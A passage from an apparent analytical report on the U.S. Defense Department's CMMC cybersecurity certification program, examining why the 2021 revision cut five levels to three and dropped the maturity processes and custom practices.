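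DoD had banned plans of action because firms could use them to put off requirements indefinitely. Allowing plans with deadlines would have prevented this without failing a firm over one missing item, and DoD later allowed limited plans. The ban also does not seem to have been well understood, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce expected contractors to use plans of action to close their gaps at Level 3.

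Some gaps were also outside a firm's control. Singer reported that none of the computer-controlled machine tools in his last 33 assessments could run an encrypted parts program. Workers usually loaded unencrypted programs from a USB stick. A machine shop could lock up the USB sticks and keep the machines off its main network, but it could not buy a machine that met the requirement. DoD's scoring method for SP 800-171 left some room for such exceptions, and Singer wanted CMMC to allow them explicitly.

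Assessors were also in short supply. At the time of the hearing, there were about 100 provisional assessors and two C3PAOs, with more than 400 other organizations waiting. A C3PAO had to meet Level 3 itself, and its assessors needed background investigations that few companies could arrange. Singer asked DoD to relax both conditions. This would have helped his own company, which was applying to become a C3PAO and had scored only 81 out of 110 on SP 800-171.

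He cited an estimate that the work would take more than 8,000 people until October 2025. That seems too high, because it assumed that all 300,000 firms needed a certificate by then, whereas DoD expected only 129,810 to seek one in the first five years. Certifying that many firms would have taken about 1,400 full-time assessors from the date of the hearing, based on DoD's hours and mix of levels for small firms. The actual number would be higher, because larger firms take longer to assess and the earliest certificates would come up for renewal. DoD would therefore have needed at least 14 times as many assessors as it had, so his complaint was valid even if the estimate was too high.

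### Duplicate schemes and unnecessary certificates

Many contractors were already paying for other security certifications. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed four schemes that it expected DoD to recognize, including FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, and the international ISO 27001 standards. It wanted DoD to put in writing which CMMC level each one corresponded to. DoD's interim rule two months earlier had dealt mostly with duplication among DoD's own assessments. DoD promised that these assessments would not duplicate one another except in rare circumstances, and estimated that this would save $49.4 million a year. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of CMMC, and it does not help a cloud provider that needs both FedRAMP and CMMC.

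Dunbar asked why DoD had created a new standard instead of sending outside assessors to check compliance with SP 800-171. DoD had already argued in the interim rule that SP 800-171 did not do enough against advanced persistent threats. But that argument explains the extra practices at Levels 4 and 5 better than the 20 added at Level 3, where most firms with CUI would be.

Small firms also feared that prime contractors would demand a higher level than the work required. The interim rule tied a subcontractor's level to the sensitivity of the information it received, but left the prime to apply that test. Williams told the House Committee on Small Business that DoD should forbid primes from asking for more than necessary. Such a ban was reasonable, because a prime that demands Level 3 from every subcontractor avoids the risk of setting a level too low, while the subcontractors pay to meet the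 requirement.

There was less evidence that primes were already doing this. In IPC's survey of manufacturers, 36 percent had heard from a prime which level it expected. That level matched the manufacturer's own view for 32 percent of those surveyed and differed for only 4 percent. However, the survey took place early in the rollout, and most of the firms handled CUI and so needed Level 3 anyway.

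Uncertainty about CUI may have been a bigger cause of unnecessary certificates. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reported that contractors of all sizes were unsure what counted as CUI and who had to mark it. Singer gave the subcommittee the example of a small firm that paints or coats parts, which would need Level 3 if a prime sent it a drawing showing where to put a label plate. Williams and Dunbar suggested that small firms could view such information on a system run by DoD or the prime, without bringing it onto their own networks. A coating shop might then have stayed at Level 1.

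### Were five levels the problem?

Most of these complaints had little to do with the number of levels. A three-level scheme with the same requirements for CUI would have had the same shortage of assessors, ban on plans of action and trouble with reimbursement. The National Defense Industrial Association's page *CMMC Implementation* mentions the "five-tiered" system, but the concerns it lists are costs, clarity and implementation.

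Some objections did concern the levels. In IPC's survey, 20 percent of respondents did not know which level they would need. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked whether every contractor would need a round-the-clock security operations center, although DoD required this only at Levels 4 and 5. The SBA Office of Advocacy worried in 2019 that a lower-level certificate would not bring in enough work to keep a small firm in business. This concern was justified for Level 2, because DoD planned no contracts that required it.

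The most common objection about levels was to the jump from Level 1 to Level 3. Dunbar estimated that Level 3 would cost ten to twenty times as much as Level 1, and by DoD's own averages it would cost sixty times as much. But the witnesses did not propose closing this gap by removing levels. Williams wanted to keep as many firms as possible at Level 1. Singer wanted DoD to treat a drawing of a single part as less sensitive than a drawing of a whole assembly, which would have meant finer distinctions within CUI. He also suggested Level 2 as an interim standard for C3PAOs, the only practical use anyone at the hearing proposed for that level.

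DoD's figures suggest that cutting levels alone would have saved little. DoD expected small firms' costs to peak at $4.0 billion in year 7 of the rollout, with Level 3 accounting for 83 percent of the total, Level 2 for 13 percent, and Levels 4 and 5 together for 1 percent. Without Level 2, a firm that would have stopped there would either have stayed at Level 1 or paid more to reach Level 3. The largest possible saving was within Level 3. Of the $60,009 average yearly cost there, about $43,000 was for the 20 custom practices and three maturity processes, and about $17,000 was for the assessment.

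## What did the 2021 review change, and why did Levels 2 and 4 go?

DoD began to reconsider CMMC 1.0 only about four months after it entered the contract rules. The Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered an internal review in March 2021, and in November DoD announced CMMC 2.0. The new version dropped Levels 2 and 4, renumbered the levels above Level 1, and let many firms assess themselves. DoD said it dropped the two levels because they had only ever been transition steps. The evidence supports this for Level 2 but is much weaker for Level 4.

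### The review and the two notices

In its reply to GAO, DoD said the review was a 150-day assessment, supported by its cybersecurity and acquisition leaders and informed by more than 850 public comments on the interim rule. DoD was probably counting separate points rather than letters, since GAO found 189 comments containing more than 800 items.

The reviewers had very little experience with CMMC to go on. DoD had planned to include it in up to 15 contracts in fiscal year 2021 but included it in none. Only organizations that wanted to become assessors had gone through an assessment. DoD had also run simulated assessments of one contractor and its subcontractors, starting in April 2020. The reviewers therefore relied on comments and forecasts, and could not check, for example, how many firms would choose to stop at Level 2.

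Contractors heard little during the review. The program office had two full-time staff in August 2021. Its officials told GAO that the review was one of the things limiting what they could tell industry. As of October 2021, the office had not updated its website since December 2020.

The Department of Defense (DoD) announced the outcome on 4 November 2021 in its release *Strategic Direction for Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2021). It also filed a notice, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021), with the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Federal Register put the text on public display, with publication planned for the next day, but DoD then withdrew the notice. According to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts (2021), the Federal Register's editors recorded the withdrawal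 without giving a reason. DoD published a revised notice under the same title on 17 November.

The two texts make mostly the same changes. In the withdrawn text, DoD kept the old level numbers, described the Level 5 requirements as still under development, and did not mention government assessments. In the published text, it used the new level numbers and names and added that the government would lead assessments at the top level. These additions were probably not new policy. On 5 November, the law firm Wiley Rein had already described the three renamed levels in *Cyber Developments* (2021) and said government assessments were likely, drawing on the withdrawn notice and DoD's new CMMC website. DoD may have wanted the published notice to match the website.

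In both notices, DoD suspended the pilot contracts and promised not to approve CMMC requirements in new solicitations until it had finished two sets of regulations, one for the program and one for contracts. No contract yet contained the requirement, so the suspension mainly affected plans rather than ongoing work. DoD expected the rulemaking to take 9 to 24 months, but CMMC 2.0 only began to enter contracts four years later.

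### How the old levels match the new ones

| CMMC 1.0 | Practices and processes | CMMC 2.0 | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 17 practices | Level 1 (Foundational) | The same 17 practices | The firm |
| Level 2 | 72 practices, 2 processes | Dropped | None | Nobody |
| Level 3 | 130 practices, 3 processes | Level 2 (Advanced) | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | The firm or a C3PAO |
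| Level 4 | 156 practices, 4 processes | Dropped | None | Nobody |
| Level 5 | 171 practices, 5 processes | Level 3 (Expert) | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | The government |

In 2021, DoD planned to use some of the requirements in SP 800-172 for the new Level 3 but had not settled the details. Its later program rule set the number of these requirements at 24, according to *Additional Analysis on DoD's Final Rule for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification*.

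DoD also removed the custom practices and maturity processes, so only Level 1 kept the same requirements. DoD described the new Level 2 as "similar" to the old Level 3, which is fair, since 110 of the old level's 130 practices remained.

It also called the new Level 3 "similar" to the old Level 5, which is harder to defend. The new level has 134 requirements, fewer than either the old Level 4 or the old Level 5. But 24 of them come from NIST's enhanced standard, which deals with advanced attackers, while the old Level 5 had only 15 from the draft of that standard and the old Level 4 had 11. It would be more accurate to say that DoD replaced Levels 4 and 5 with a single new level than that it deleted Level 4 and kept Level 5.

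### Were Levels 2 and 4 only transition steps?

DoD gave no reason in either notice for dropping Levels 2 and 4. *CMMC 1.0 & CMMC 2.0*, a web page by a company that sells compliance help, attributes a reason to DoD, quoting it as saying that the levels were "developed as transition levels and never intended to be assessed requirements." A law firm's alert on JD Supra, *DoD Revamps Contractor Cybersecurity Requirements With CMMC 2.0*, also refers to earlier DoD statements that both were transition levels. Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts, described those statements differently, saying that DoD had called Level 2 a step toward Level 3 but had grouped Levels 4 and 5 together as protection for particularly sensitive information.

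The interim rule supports Covington's account. In it, DoD described Level 2 as an "optional intermediary step" for contractors on their way to Level 3, which fits its plan not to require Level 2 in contracts. DoD had also published assessment guides only for Levels 1 and 3.

Even for Level 2, though, the claim that DoD never meant to assess it is not quite right. DoD had estimated the cost of an assessment and expected about a tenth of small firms to get a certificate. DoD's statement makes more sense if "assessed requirements" means requirements that a firm would have to pass to win a contract.

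The claim is much weaker for Level 4. DoD did not describe it as a transition step in the interim rule's summary of the levels. It compared costs with revenue using firms working on contracts that could require Level 4 or 5. For every year of the rollout, it forecast as many small firms at Level 4 as at Level 5. If Level 4 had been a step toward Level 5, we might expect the Level 4 firms to appear earlier in the forecast.

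Level 4 would also have been an odd intermediate step, because a firm that reached it would already have taken on most of the extra cost of going from Level 3 to Level 5. By DoD's averages, moving from Level 3 to Level 4 would have added about $312,000 a year to a small firm's costs, and going on to Level 5 would have added another $111,000. Level 2 was much closer to the midpoint in cost between Levels 1 and 3, at $27,000 a year more than Level 1 and $32,000 less than Level 3.

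There are better explanations for dropping Level 4. It had the same purpose as Level 5, and DoD expected very few firms at either. DoD officials also told GAO in 2021 that Levels 4 and 5 were not final and would include more practices, such as some from SP 800-172. NIST had published the final version of that standard in February 2021, a month before the review began, so DoD had to revisit both levels anyway. NIST did not divide its enhanced requirements into an easier and a harder set, so DoD would have had to keep doing so itself. DoD did not give this as its reason, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that Level 4 was a transition level.

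### Should DoD have kept a stepping stone?

The best argument for keeping the old Level 2 is that without it, a firm moving from the new Level 1 to the new Level 2 goes from 17 requirements to 110. Under CMMC 1.0, the firm could have added 48 of the missing requirements first and the other 45 later, with an outside assessor checking its work in between. This would have suited a machine shop that was a third of the way to meeting SP 800-171. The shop might also have used its certificate to show a prime contractor that it was making progress.

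But the shop would have paid a lot for this. Getting a Level 2 certificate before moving up to Level 3 would have meant paying for two assessments, and the first would have added 44 percent to the cost of the second. Until it reached Level 3, the shop still could not have received missile drawings. If it only wanted a sensible order for the work, it could have followed the Level 2 list without buying a certificate.

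DoD also had an easier way to see partial progress. A firm with CUI already had to report its SP 800-171 score and the date by which it expected to reach the full 110 points. A score shows much more about progress than one extra level, but its weakness is that the firm calculates it itself.

I think the case against the stepping stone is stronger, as long as DoD won't accept the intermediate certificate for any work. DoD could have accepted Level 2 for the least sensitive CUI, which would have given firms a reason to get that certificate. But those firms would have held CUI without multifactor authentication on ordinary network logins, although their contracts already required it. In CMMC 2.0, DoD kept the same 110 requirements for all CUI and relaxed the checking for some of it.

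### Three levels and four combinations

CMMC 2.0 no longer required a C3PAO assessment for every firm. The type of assessment now depended on the level and, for the new Level 2, also on the contract.

At Level 1, a firm now assesses itself every year and one of its leaders affirms the result. By DoD's earlier figures, this saves small firms about $180 million in C3PAO fees over each three-year cycle (97,992 firms at $1,833 each). Firms must do the assessment three times as often, so the extra staff time could offset part of the saving. DoD also gave up the visits it had hoped would help identify the companies in its supply chain. That seems a reasonable trade for firms that hold only delivery schedules and similar information.

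DoD split Level 2 assessments into two kinds, with the same security requirements for both. Contracts involving CUI in "prioritized acquisitions" would need a C3PAO assessment, while the rest would need only a yearly self-assessment and an affirmation. DoD's overview of the model, which Inside Defense quoted, said C3PAO assessments were for "critical national security information" and self-assessments were for "select programs". Morrison Foerster's *Department of Defense Pivots on CMMC* pointed out that DoD had not defined the first term, so a contractor such as a machine shop could not tell whether it would have to pay for a C3PAO assessment.

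The split between self-assessment and outside assessment at Level 2 nearly disappeared within months. Friedman (2022), in *Pentagon plans to eliminate proposed bifurcation for CMMC level two assessments*, reported in February that DoD was changing its plan after reviewing which CUI needed protection at Level 2. DoD's David McKeown estimated that month that nearly all contractors either needed an outside assessment or held only FCI, which left hardly any to assess themselves at Level 2.

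DoD ultimately kept the split but made the test clearer. Crowell & Moring's *An Unwaivering Commitment to CMMC* explains that, under DoD's later guidance, self-assessment is enough only if the CUI falls outside a group of defense categories in the government's CUI registry. The group includes controlled technical information and naval nuclear propulsion information. The machine shop's missile drawings would almost certainly count as controlled technical information, so the shop would need a C3PAO. A contractor whose only CUI was personnel records could assess itself.

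Government staff do the Level 3 assessments. DoD had argued in the interim rule that its own assessors were best suited to checking a smaller group of firms working on priority programs. Level 3 fits that description well, since DoD had expected few firms at the old Levels 4 and 5.

The three levels therefore produce four combinations of level and assessment type. The intervals below come from the Department of Defense's *CMMC FAQs*. The interval for Level 2 self-assessments has changed since 2021, when DoD planned to make them yearly.

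| Level | Who assesses | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm | Every year | A boot maker with an unpublished delivery schedule |
| 2 | The firm | Every three years | A contractor whose only CUI is personnel records |
| 2 | A C3PAO | Every three years | A machine shop with missile drawings |
| 3 | The government | Every three years | A supplier to one of DoD's most critical programs |

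Under CMMC 1.0, DoD also had four options when it wrote a contract, because it planned to require only Levels 1, 3, 4 and 5. The 2021 change therefore gave DoD's buyers no fewer options, but it cut from five to three the number of sets of requirements that DoD had to maintain and contractors had to learn.

The level number also became less informative. Two suppliers can both be at Level 2 even though an outside assessor has checked only one of them. DoD explained in its assessment guide that a self-assessment would not result in a Level 2 certification, according to Inside Defense. A prime contractor choosing between two such suppliers needs to know the assessment type as well as the level.

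### Fix plans and waivers

DoD also reversed its ban on plans of action for fixing gaps after an assessment. In the published notice, it promised a "time-bound and enforceable" process but left the details for later. Under the rule it proposed in December 2023, a firm could use a plan for certain requirements but had to close the gaps within 180 days of the assessment, according to Covington's *DoD Issues Proposed Rule Implementing CMMC* (2024).

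Some change of this kind was hard to avoid. DIBCAC officials told GAO that only about 16 percent of the 110 companies they assessed in fiscal years 2019 and 2020 met every requirement. By October 2021, after further assessments, the figure had risen only to about 22 percent. (DoD's interim rule gave 36 percent, but that was for on-site assessments, so it may cover a different group.) The 78 to 84 percent that fell short would have failed under CMMC 1.0, even before an assessor looked at the 20 custom practices.

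For a firm that meets nearly all the requirements, a fix plan serves part of the purpose of an intermediate level, and serves it better, because the firm can win the contract while it closes the last gaps. It does little for a firm that meets only a third of them. The deadline also resolves DoD's original objection to such plans, as long as DoD enforces it.

DoD was less definite about waivers. It wrote in the notice that it planned to develop a "selective, time-bound" process "if needed and approved". GAO understood that this would cover certain mission-critical needs. Such a waiver would let DoD buy something urgent from a firm that had not met the requirement, without weakening the level's requirements for other firms.

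Wiley Rein concluded in November 2021 that CMMC 2.0 looked much more like DoD's existing arrangements than like the original CMMC. That was a fair reading when many firms with CUI seemed likely to assess themselves, but it became less accurate once DoD decided that tens of thousands of them would need a C3PAO assessment.

### What else may have driven the change?

DoD gave three aims in its announcement, which Intelligence Community News' *DoD announces CMMC 2.0* reproduces. It wanted to simplify the standard and clarify the rules, to concentrate the most advanced standards and third-party assessments on the highest-priority programs, and to increase its oversight of assessors' professional and ethical standards. Reed Smith's *CMMC 2 is essentially more flexible version of CMMC 1* (2021) adds that DoD wanted to cut red tape for small and medium-sized businesses. Having fewer levels clearly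 serves the first aim, while the second has more to do with who needs an assessor. In March 2026, GAO similarly attributed the streamlining to concerns about the complexity of the first framework.

Covington suspected that the shortage of assessors mattered too, and expected the new self-assessments to leave DoD much less constrained by the number of assessors. The shortage was still serious in November 2021, when there were five fully certified C3PAOs and more than 190 candidates waiting for DIBCAC to assess them. DoD planned 7,500 assessments in fiscal year 2022 and more than 90,000 at full implementation. GAO said delays in certifying assessors were part of the reason the pilots had not started.

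Dropping levels would have done little about the shortage of assessors. Based on DoD's forecast for small firms, the old Level 2 would have taken about 10 percent of assessors' hours and Level 4 less than 0.1 percent. If the Level 2 firms had gone straight to the old Level 3, the total would have gone up. Self-assessment at Level 1 saved roughly another 8 percent. Only the split within the new Level 2 could have saved a large share of the hours, and that saving was much smaller under McKeown's estimate three months later. The shortage is therefore a plausible reason for allowing self-assessment, but a poor explanation for having three levels.

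DoD may also have wanted to put CMMC on firmer legal footing. It had issued the contracting rules for CMMC 1.0 without a prior comment period, and those rules pointed contractors to a model on a DoD website. For CMMC 2.0, it planned to set out the program in dedicated regulations and take public comments on them, which would make the program harder to challenge or to change without notice. This motive explains the new rulemaking but not the cut to three levels, since DoD could have written regulations for five.

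A change of leadership may have made it easier to drop parts of the original design. The Deputy Secretary ordered the review two months after a new administration took office, and the under secretary who had launched CMMC 1.0 had left the job. DoD did not present the review as a change of political direction, and GAO did not suggest it was one. Federal News Network noted that GAO had largely completed its December 2021 report before DoD announced CMMC 2.0, so GAO was better placed to describe the problems with the first version than to explain why DoD chose the second.

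## Why were the maturity processes and the custom practices removed?

The Department of Defense (DoD) did not explain the removal. Its notice of 17 November 2021 only listed "removing CMMC-unique practices and all maturity processes from all levels" among other changes. Cost is the most likely reason. The processes and custom practices made up more than two-thirds of what DoD expected the old Level 3 to cost a small firm each year, and they were the only part of that level that contracts did not already require.

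Other rules still require much of what the maturity processes did, but some of the custom practices, such as making backups and filtering spam, have no replacement at the new Level 2.

### Where the maturity processes came from

The Software Engineering Institute, whose engineers helped design CMMC 1.0, had been building maturity models since the late 1980s, at first to help DoD judge the companies that wrote its software. The best known is Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), which has five levels and, like CMMC 1.0, calls the highest "optimizing". The institute's CERT Resilience Management Model applies the same approach to keeping an organization running through attacks and other disruptions. *CMMC Appendices* (2020), by Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, acknowledges decades of research with both models, but the designers took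 CMMC's maturity processes from the Resilience Management Model.

Both models are meant to achieve what their designers call institutionalization, which means an activity becomes a habit of the whole organization and does not depend on one careful employee. CMMC 1.0 had five processes for this, and a firm had to apply each one to every domain, such as access control or incident response.

| CMMC 1.0 level | What the firm had to do in each domain | Matching topic in the Resilience Management Model |
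|---|---|---|
| 2 | Establish a policy that includes the domain | Governance |
| 2 | Document how it carries out the practices | Governance or planning (the appendices give both) |
| 3 | Establish, maintain and resource a plan | Planning and resources |
| 4 | Review and measure its activities for effectiveness | Monitoring and control |
| 5 | Standardize and optimize its approach across the organization | Defined processes and improvement |

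At Level 4, a firm had to choose metrics for its access control, compare the results with its plan, and track each correction to completion. At Level 5, it had to write a standard approach that its units could adapt, and to collect their lessons in a shared library. The Level 5 requirements suit an aircraft manufacturer with a dozen sites, but a small firm may have only one unit.

### The evidence for one domain, and for 17

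Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory's *CMMC Assessment Guide* (2020) required an assessor to establish 19 facts about the maturity processes for access control at Level 3.

Seven were about the policy. It had to state its purpose and scope, assign responsibilities, direct the writing of procedures, and include any regulations it addressed. Managers had to endorse it and send it to the people concerned, and the firm had to review it periodically.

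Three of the requirements were that the firm write down its procedures and follow them, make sure they specified the activities needed to carry out the policy, and keep them up to date.

The other nine concerned the plan. It had to provide oversight of the policy and contain a mission or vision statement, strategic goals, the relevant standards, and a list of activities with due dates and resources. The firm also had to show that it had assigned people with the right skills, set aside enough money, provided tools and training, and involved the relevant stakeholders in allocating resources.

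The three processes were the same in every domain, so assessors would have had 323 such facts to check across the 17 domains. On paper, that is slightly more than for the whole of the existing standard, since NIST's companion document, SP 800-171A, has 320 assessment objectives for all 110 requirements of SP 800-171.

In practice, the burden would have been smaller. One policy could cover several domains, and an assessor might need to review a single consolidated plan only once, which would bring the total down to 179. The firm still had to document all 130 practices, but a handwritten desk procedure was enough. The machine shop could have met the requirements with a short policy signed by its owner, one plan with a budget, and written steps for each practice, which would probably have taken the longest.

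### Were the processes worth having?

The argument for the maturity processes is that security measures decay in the three years between assessments. Suppose the machine shop's IT employee reviews the logs every week and closes the accounts of people who leave. If that employee quits a month after the assessment and nobody else knows about these jobs, the shop keeps its certificate while its security gets worse. A written procedure, a named person and a budget make this less likely. In 2026, contractors again complained that a check at one point in time is not the same as security.

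This argument applies to small firms at least as much as to large ones, since small firms are more likely to depend on one person. The Inspector General's later audit of research contractors also found that four had left unused accounts active, which is the kind of neglect the processes were meant to prevent. But SP 800-171 already required firms to disable such accounts, and the audit doesn't show whether the contractors had once done so and then stopped, or had never started.

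Cost was the most common argument against the processes. The Net Effect's *Announcing CMMC 2.0 and The Way Forward* (2021), a consultant's newsletter sent out on the day of the announcement, describes documentation as a major part of the expense of the old Level 3 and calls its reduction a win for small contractors. We can't check this against DoD's estimate of about $43,000 a year, because that figure also covered the custom practices. But Stewart and Hoover offer some support for the newsletter's claim. Hoover said that six of the 20 custom practices should add no cost beyond SP 800-171, which would leave the processes and the other 14 practices as the source of the extra cost.

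The processes also required judgments on which two assessors could easily disagree. An assessor had to decide whether staff had "appropriate" skills, whether oversight was "proper", and which stakeholders were "relevant". The *CMMC Assessment Guide* has worked examples for practices such as limiting what each user can do, but its entry for examples under the access control processes is "None". This would have been a problem for a new profession with about 100 provisional assessors, especially when a firm could lose its certificate over a single failed requirement.

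Some of the objectives had little to do with security. In March 2020, the designers described a mission or vision statement as something that a plan "typically" includes. By November, assessors had to establish that the plan included one. If they had applied the guide strictly, a shop with excellent access control could have failed because its plan had no mission statement.

The best argument for removing the processes is that they overlapped with SP 800-171. The standard already requires a firm to assess its security measures periodically, monitor them continuously, plan how to fix deficiencies, and keep its system security plan up to date. They cover most of what CMMC 1.0 required in a Level 3 plan and some of what it required in Level 4 reviews. NIST had left general policies and procedures out of the standard because it expected firms to have them anyway, and assessors can ask to see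 them when checking an ordinary requirement. The Net Effect newsletter warned contractors that nearly half of the requirements still need some kind of documentation.

CMMC 2.0 deals with decay differently, by requiring a senior official at each firm to affirm every year that the firm still complies, including in the years between C3PAO assessments. A false affirmation can expose the firm to a claim for defrauding the government. This gives the owner of the machine shop a strong reason to ask whether anyone is still reviewing the logs, and it costs much less than 17 sets of process evidence. The affirmation is weaker in one respect, because nobody from outside the firm checks that the work has staff and a budget.

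DoD therefore probably lost little protection by removing the processes. It mainly lost outside evidence about how firms managed their security, which they still had a duty to maintain.

### The 20 custom practices

The custom practices are harder to dismiss than the maturity processes. CMMC 1.0 had 20 of them at or below Level 3. The table below groups them by theme and shows what Revision 2 of SP 800-171, the edition DoD enforces, already required on each theme, and what NIST added in Revision 3, published in May 2024.

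| Theme | Custom practices | Already in Revision 2 | Added in Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Review audit logs; collect them in a central place | Correlating log reviews, which assumes that firms do them | Reviewing logs at set intervals |
| Incidents | Detect and report events; sort them by seriousness; respond by written procedures; find root causes | A capability to handle incidents from preparation to recovery | An incident response plan |
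| Backups | Make and test backups; make them complete and resilient | Keeping CUI in backups confidential | No duty to make backups |
| Email and web | Filter spam; block forged email; test suspicious email in isolation; filter requests for website addresses | Protection against malicious code; scanning files from outside | Nothing equivalent |
| Risk | Assess and rank risks; plan how to reduce them; separate unsupported products; act on shared threat intelligence | Risk assessments; fixing vulnerabilities; acting on security alerts | Replacing unsupported products; responding to assessment findings |
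| Handling of CUI | Write procedures for CUI; ban posting it on outside websites | Rules for storing, marking and transporting CUI; control of what the firm publishes on its own sites | Written policies and procedures; rules of behavior for users |
| Network equipment and software | Encrypt sessions that manage network devices; check the security of software written in-house | Encrypted remote access; secure engineering principles | Nothing equivalent |

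DoD invented few of these practices. The *CMMC Appendices* list related material in other published sources for 18 of the 20. The exceptions are the procedures for handling CUI and the ban on posting it on outside websites. Sixteen of the practices have a related control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalog for the government's own systems.

About half of the 20 custom practices overlapped heavily with Revision 2. For instance, Revision 2 already required an incident-handling capability that covers detection, analysis and recovery, and a firm can hardly run one without noticing events and sorting them by seriousness, as the custom practices required. Removing the custom practices made more difference to backups, email and unsupported products.

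CMMC 1.0 required a Level 2 firm to back up its data regularly and test the backups. At Level 3, the backups also had to be complete, comprehensive and resilient. The machine shop might have copied its drawings and accounts every night to a disk that it then disconnected, and restored a few files each month to check that the copies worked. If criminals had encrypted its network and demanded a ransom, the shop could have been working again within days.

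SP 800-171 requires firms to protect the CUI in their backups but doesn't require them to make backups, because it covers only confidentiality and a backup can't make stolen information secret again. Without the custom practice that required backups, DoD has less assurance that a supplier can recover from an attack and deliver parts on time, but the drawings are about as safe from theft as before.

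The practices on email protected CUI more directly. A firm had to filter spam where email enters and leaves its systems, guard against forged senders, and use an isolated environment to detect malicious messages. Suppose someone at the shop receives an email that appears to come from the prime contractor, with a link to a fake login page. The malware protection in SP 800-171 might miss it because the message contains no malicious code. Multifactor authentication would help, but some attackers trick people into handing over the second factor too. Removing the email practices was probably the clearest loss of protection for CUI, though the loss may be modest because many commercial email services include spam filtering and some protection against forgery.

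Unsupported products are a common problem in manufacturing. A machine tool can easily outlast support for the operating system of the computer that runs it, and then nobody fixes newly discovered flaws. CMMC 1.0 required firms to manage such products separately and restrict them as necessary, so a machine shop could have kept the old computer on its own part of the network. In Revision 3, NIST requires firms to replace unsupported components, or to reduce the risk in another way if they can't.

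The Net Effect newsletter calls most of the custom practices "actually really good" and their absence from SP 800-171 unfortunate. It predicts that they will eventually return, along with process maturity. The prediction has proved partly right, as NIST included log reviews, unsupported products and written policies in Revision 3, but not backups or email filtering.

### Why a private list was hard to keep

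Even if most of the custom practices were sensible, DoD would have had to maintain the list itself to keep them. NIST provides the text, explanations and assessment objectives for the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and revises them after public comment. DoD and its two university contractors had to do all of this themselves for the custom practices and maturity processes.

The list also soon began to go out of date. In March 2020, the designers linked their practices to Revision 4 of SP 800-53 and version 7.1 of the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security measures from a nonprofit. By mid-2021, the publishers had replaced both. DoD would have had to review the new editions and decide whether to change any practices, at a time when the program office had two full-time staff.

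Contractors had a different problem, because their work for other customers might not count toward CMMC. A firm might already follow the CIS Controls on backups because a bank or insurer required it. But the *CMMC Appendices* warned that meeting a listed source did not mean meeting the CMMC practice, or vice versa. They described a practice as identical to its source only when the source was the FCI safeguards or SP 800-171. The firm would therefore have needed separate evidence for DoD about the same backups.

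Custom practices also made it harder for DoD to defend CMMC as a check on promises contractors had already made. After removing them, DoD could say that Level 2 added no new security requirements. McDermott's *CMMC Level 2* quotes the final program rule, in which DoD wrote that Levels 1 and 2 require nothing beyond the FCI safeguards and Revision 2 of SP 800-171. That answers the question small firms raised in 2021, when Dunbar asked why DoD needed a new standard at all.

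The main advantage of a private list is speed. When DoD saw in 2020 that SP 800-171 did too little about phishing, it could add email protections without waiting for NIST. DoD could have kept a shorter list, perhaps only the five or six practices that did not overlap with the standard. But even a short list would have needed its own guidance and assessor training, and DoD would have faced pressure to add to it.

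### How DoD chose the requirements for the new Level 3

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Say Hello to 2.0* (2021) reports DoD's estimate that about 500 companies would need the new Level 3. A separate DoD standard for so few firms would have been hard to justify when SP 800-172 served the same purpose.

DoD used only 24 of the 35 enhanced requirements in its program rule, 32 CFR Part 170. This was consistent with the standard, because NIST had designed it to let agencies choose the requirements a program needs.

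Even without the custom practices, the new Level 3 keeps part of the old Levels 4 and 5. DoD had based 15 of the old practices on the draft of SP 800-172, and 14 of them have a counterpart among the new level's 24 requirements. The exception is continuous monitoring of people and systems for suspicious behavior. A firm at the new Level 3 must still run a security operations center around the clock, have a response team that it can deploy within 24 hours, and carry out penetration tests, in which experts try to break into its systems.

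The other ten requirements have no direct predecessor among those 15. They include allowing access only from equipment the firm owns or issues, and responding when adverse information emerges about someone with access to CUI.

DoD also changed the wording. It had modified ten of the 15 practices it took from the draft, so even its borrowed practices were partly custom. For the new level, it used NIST's final text and filled in the blanks NIST had left for agencies, such as how often to run penetration tests.

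DoD also dropped the 26 custom practices at the old Levels 4 and 5. Two of these tested whether a firm's defenses worked in practice, one through periodic red teaming, in which a team imitates a real attacker, and the other through unannounced exercises. Penetration tests serve some of the same purpose, but they do not necessarily show how staff react when they don't know a test is under way.

The 11 requirements that DoD left out include some of the most unusual in SP 800-172. One is dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action. Others involve misleading attackers with false information, or using a variety of systems so that one flaw does not expose them all. DoD may have avoided those because it is hard for an assessor to judge whether a firm has enough deception or variety. That wouldn't explain leaving out dual authorization, which is easy to check and useful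 against an employee who wants to steal data.

### Waiting for NIST

DoD relied on NIST's standards instead of writing its own, but it still has to decide when to adopt each new edition. NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024. The 7012 clause required contractors to follow the edition in effect when DoD issued the solicitation, so new contracts would have switched to Revision 3 automatically. DoD prevented this by issuing a deviation from the clause earlier that month, which kept contractors on Revision 2. Otherwise, firms would have had to implement one edition while DoD prepared to assess them against another.

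The program rule also names Revision 2, so DoD would have to amend the rule to change which edition CMMC uses. Vivid Technical's *NIST 800-171 Rev 3*, a vendor's 2026 guide, confirms that DoD has not yet adopted Revision 3 for CMMC assessments, scoring or the 7012 clause. The guide adds that in April 2025 DoD published the values it would use to fill in Revision 3's blanks, such as how many failed logins a system should allow, so DoD seems to be preparing to adopt Revision 3.

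Revision 3 has 97 requirements instead of 110, but it is no easier to meet, because NIST merged many of the old requirements and added new ones, including some on supply chains. A firm that had just passed an assessment would have to rewrite much of its documentation and fill some gaps in its security. DoD has a good reason to wait, since most firms that need an assessment are still trying to meet Revision 2.

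The same thing is happening at Level 3. The later draft of NIST's revision to SP 800-172 adds 14 requirements on subjects such as network segmentation and supply chain security, according to a law firm's alert, *Updates to NIST Cybersecurity Guidance May Impact Government Contractors*. These requirements will not apply to CMMC unless DoD adopts them.

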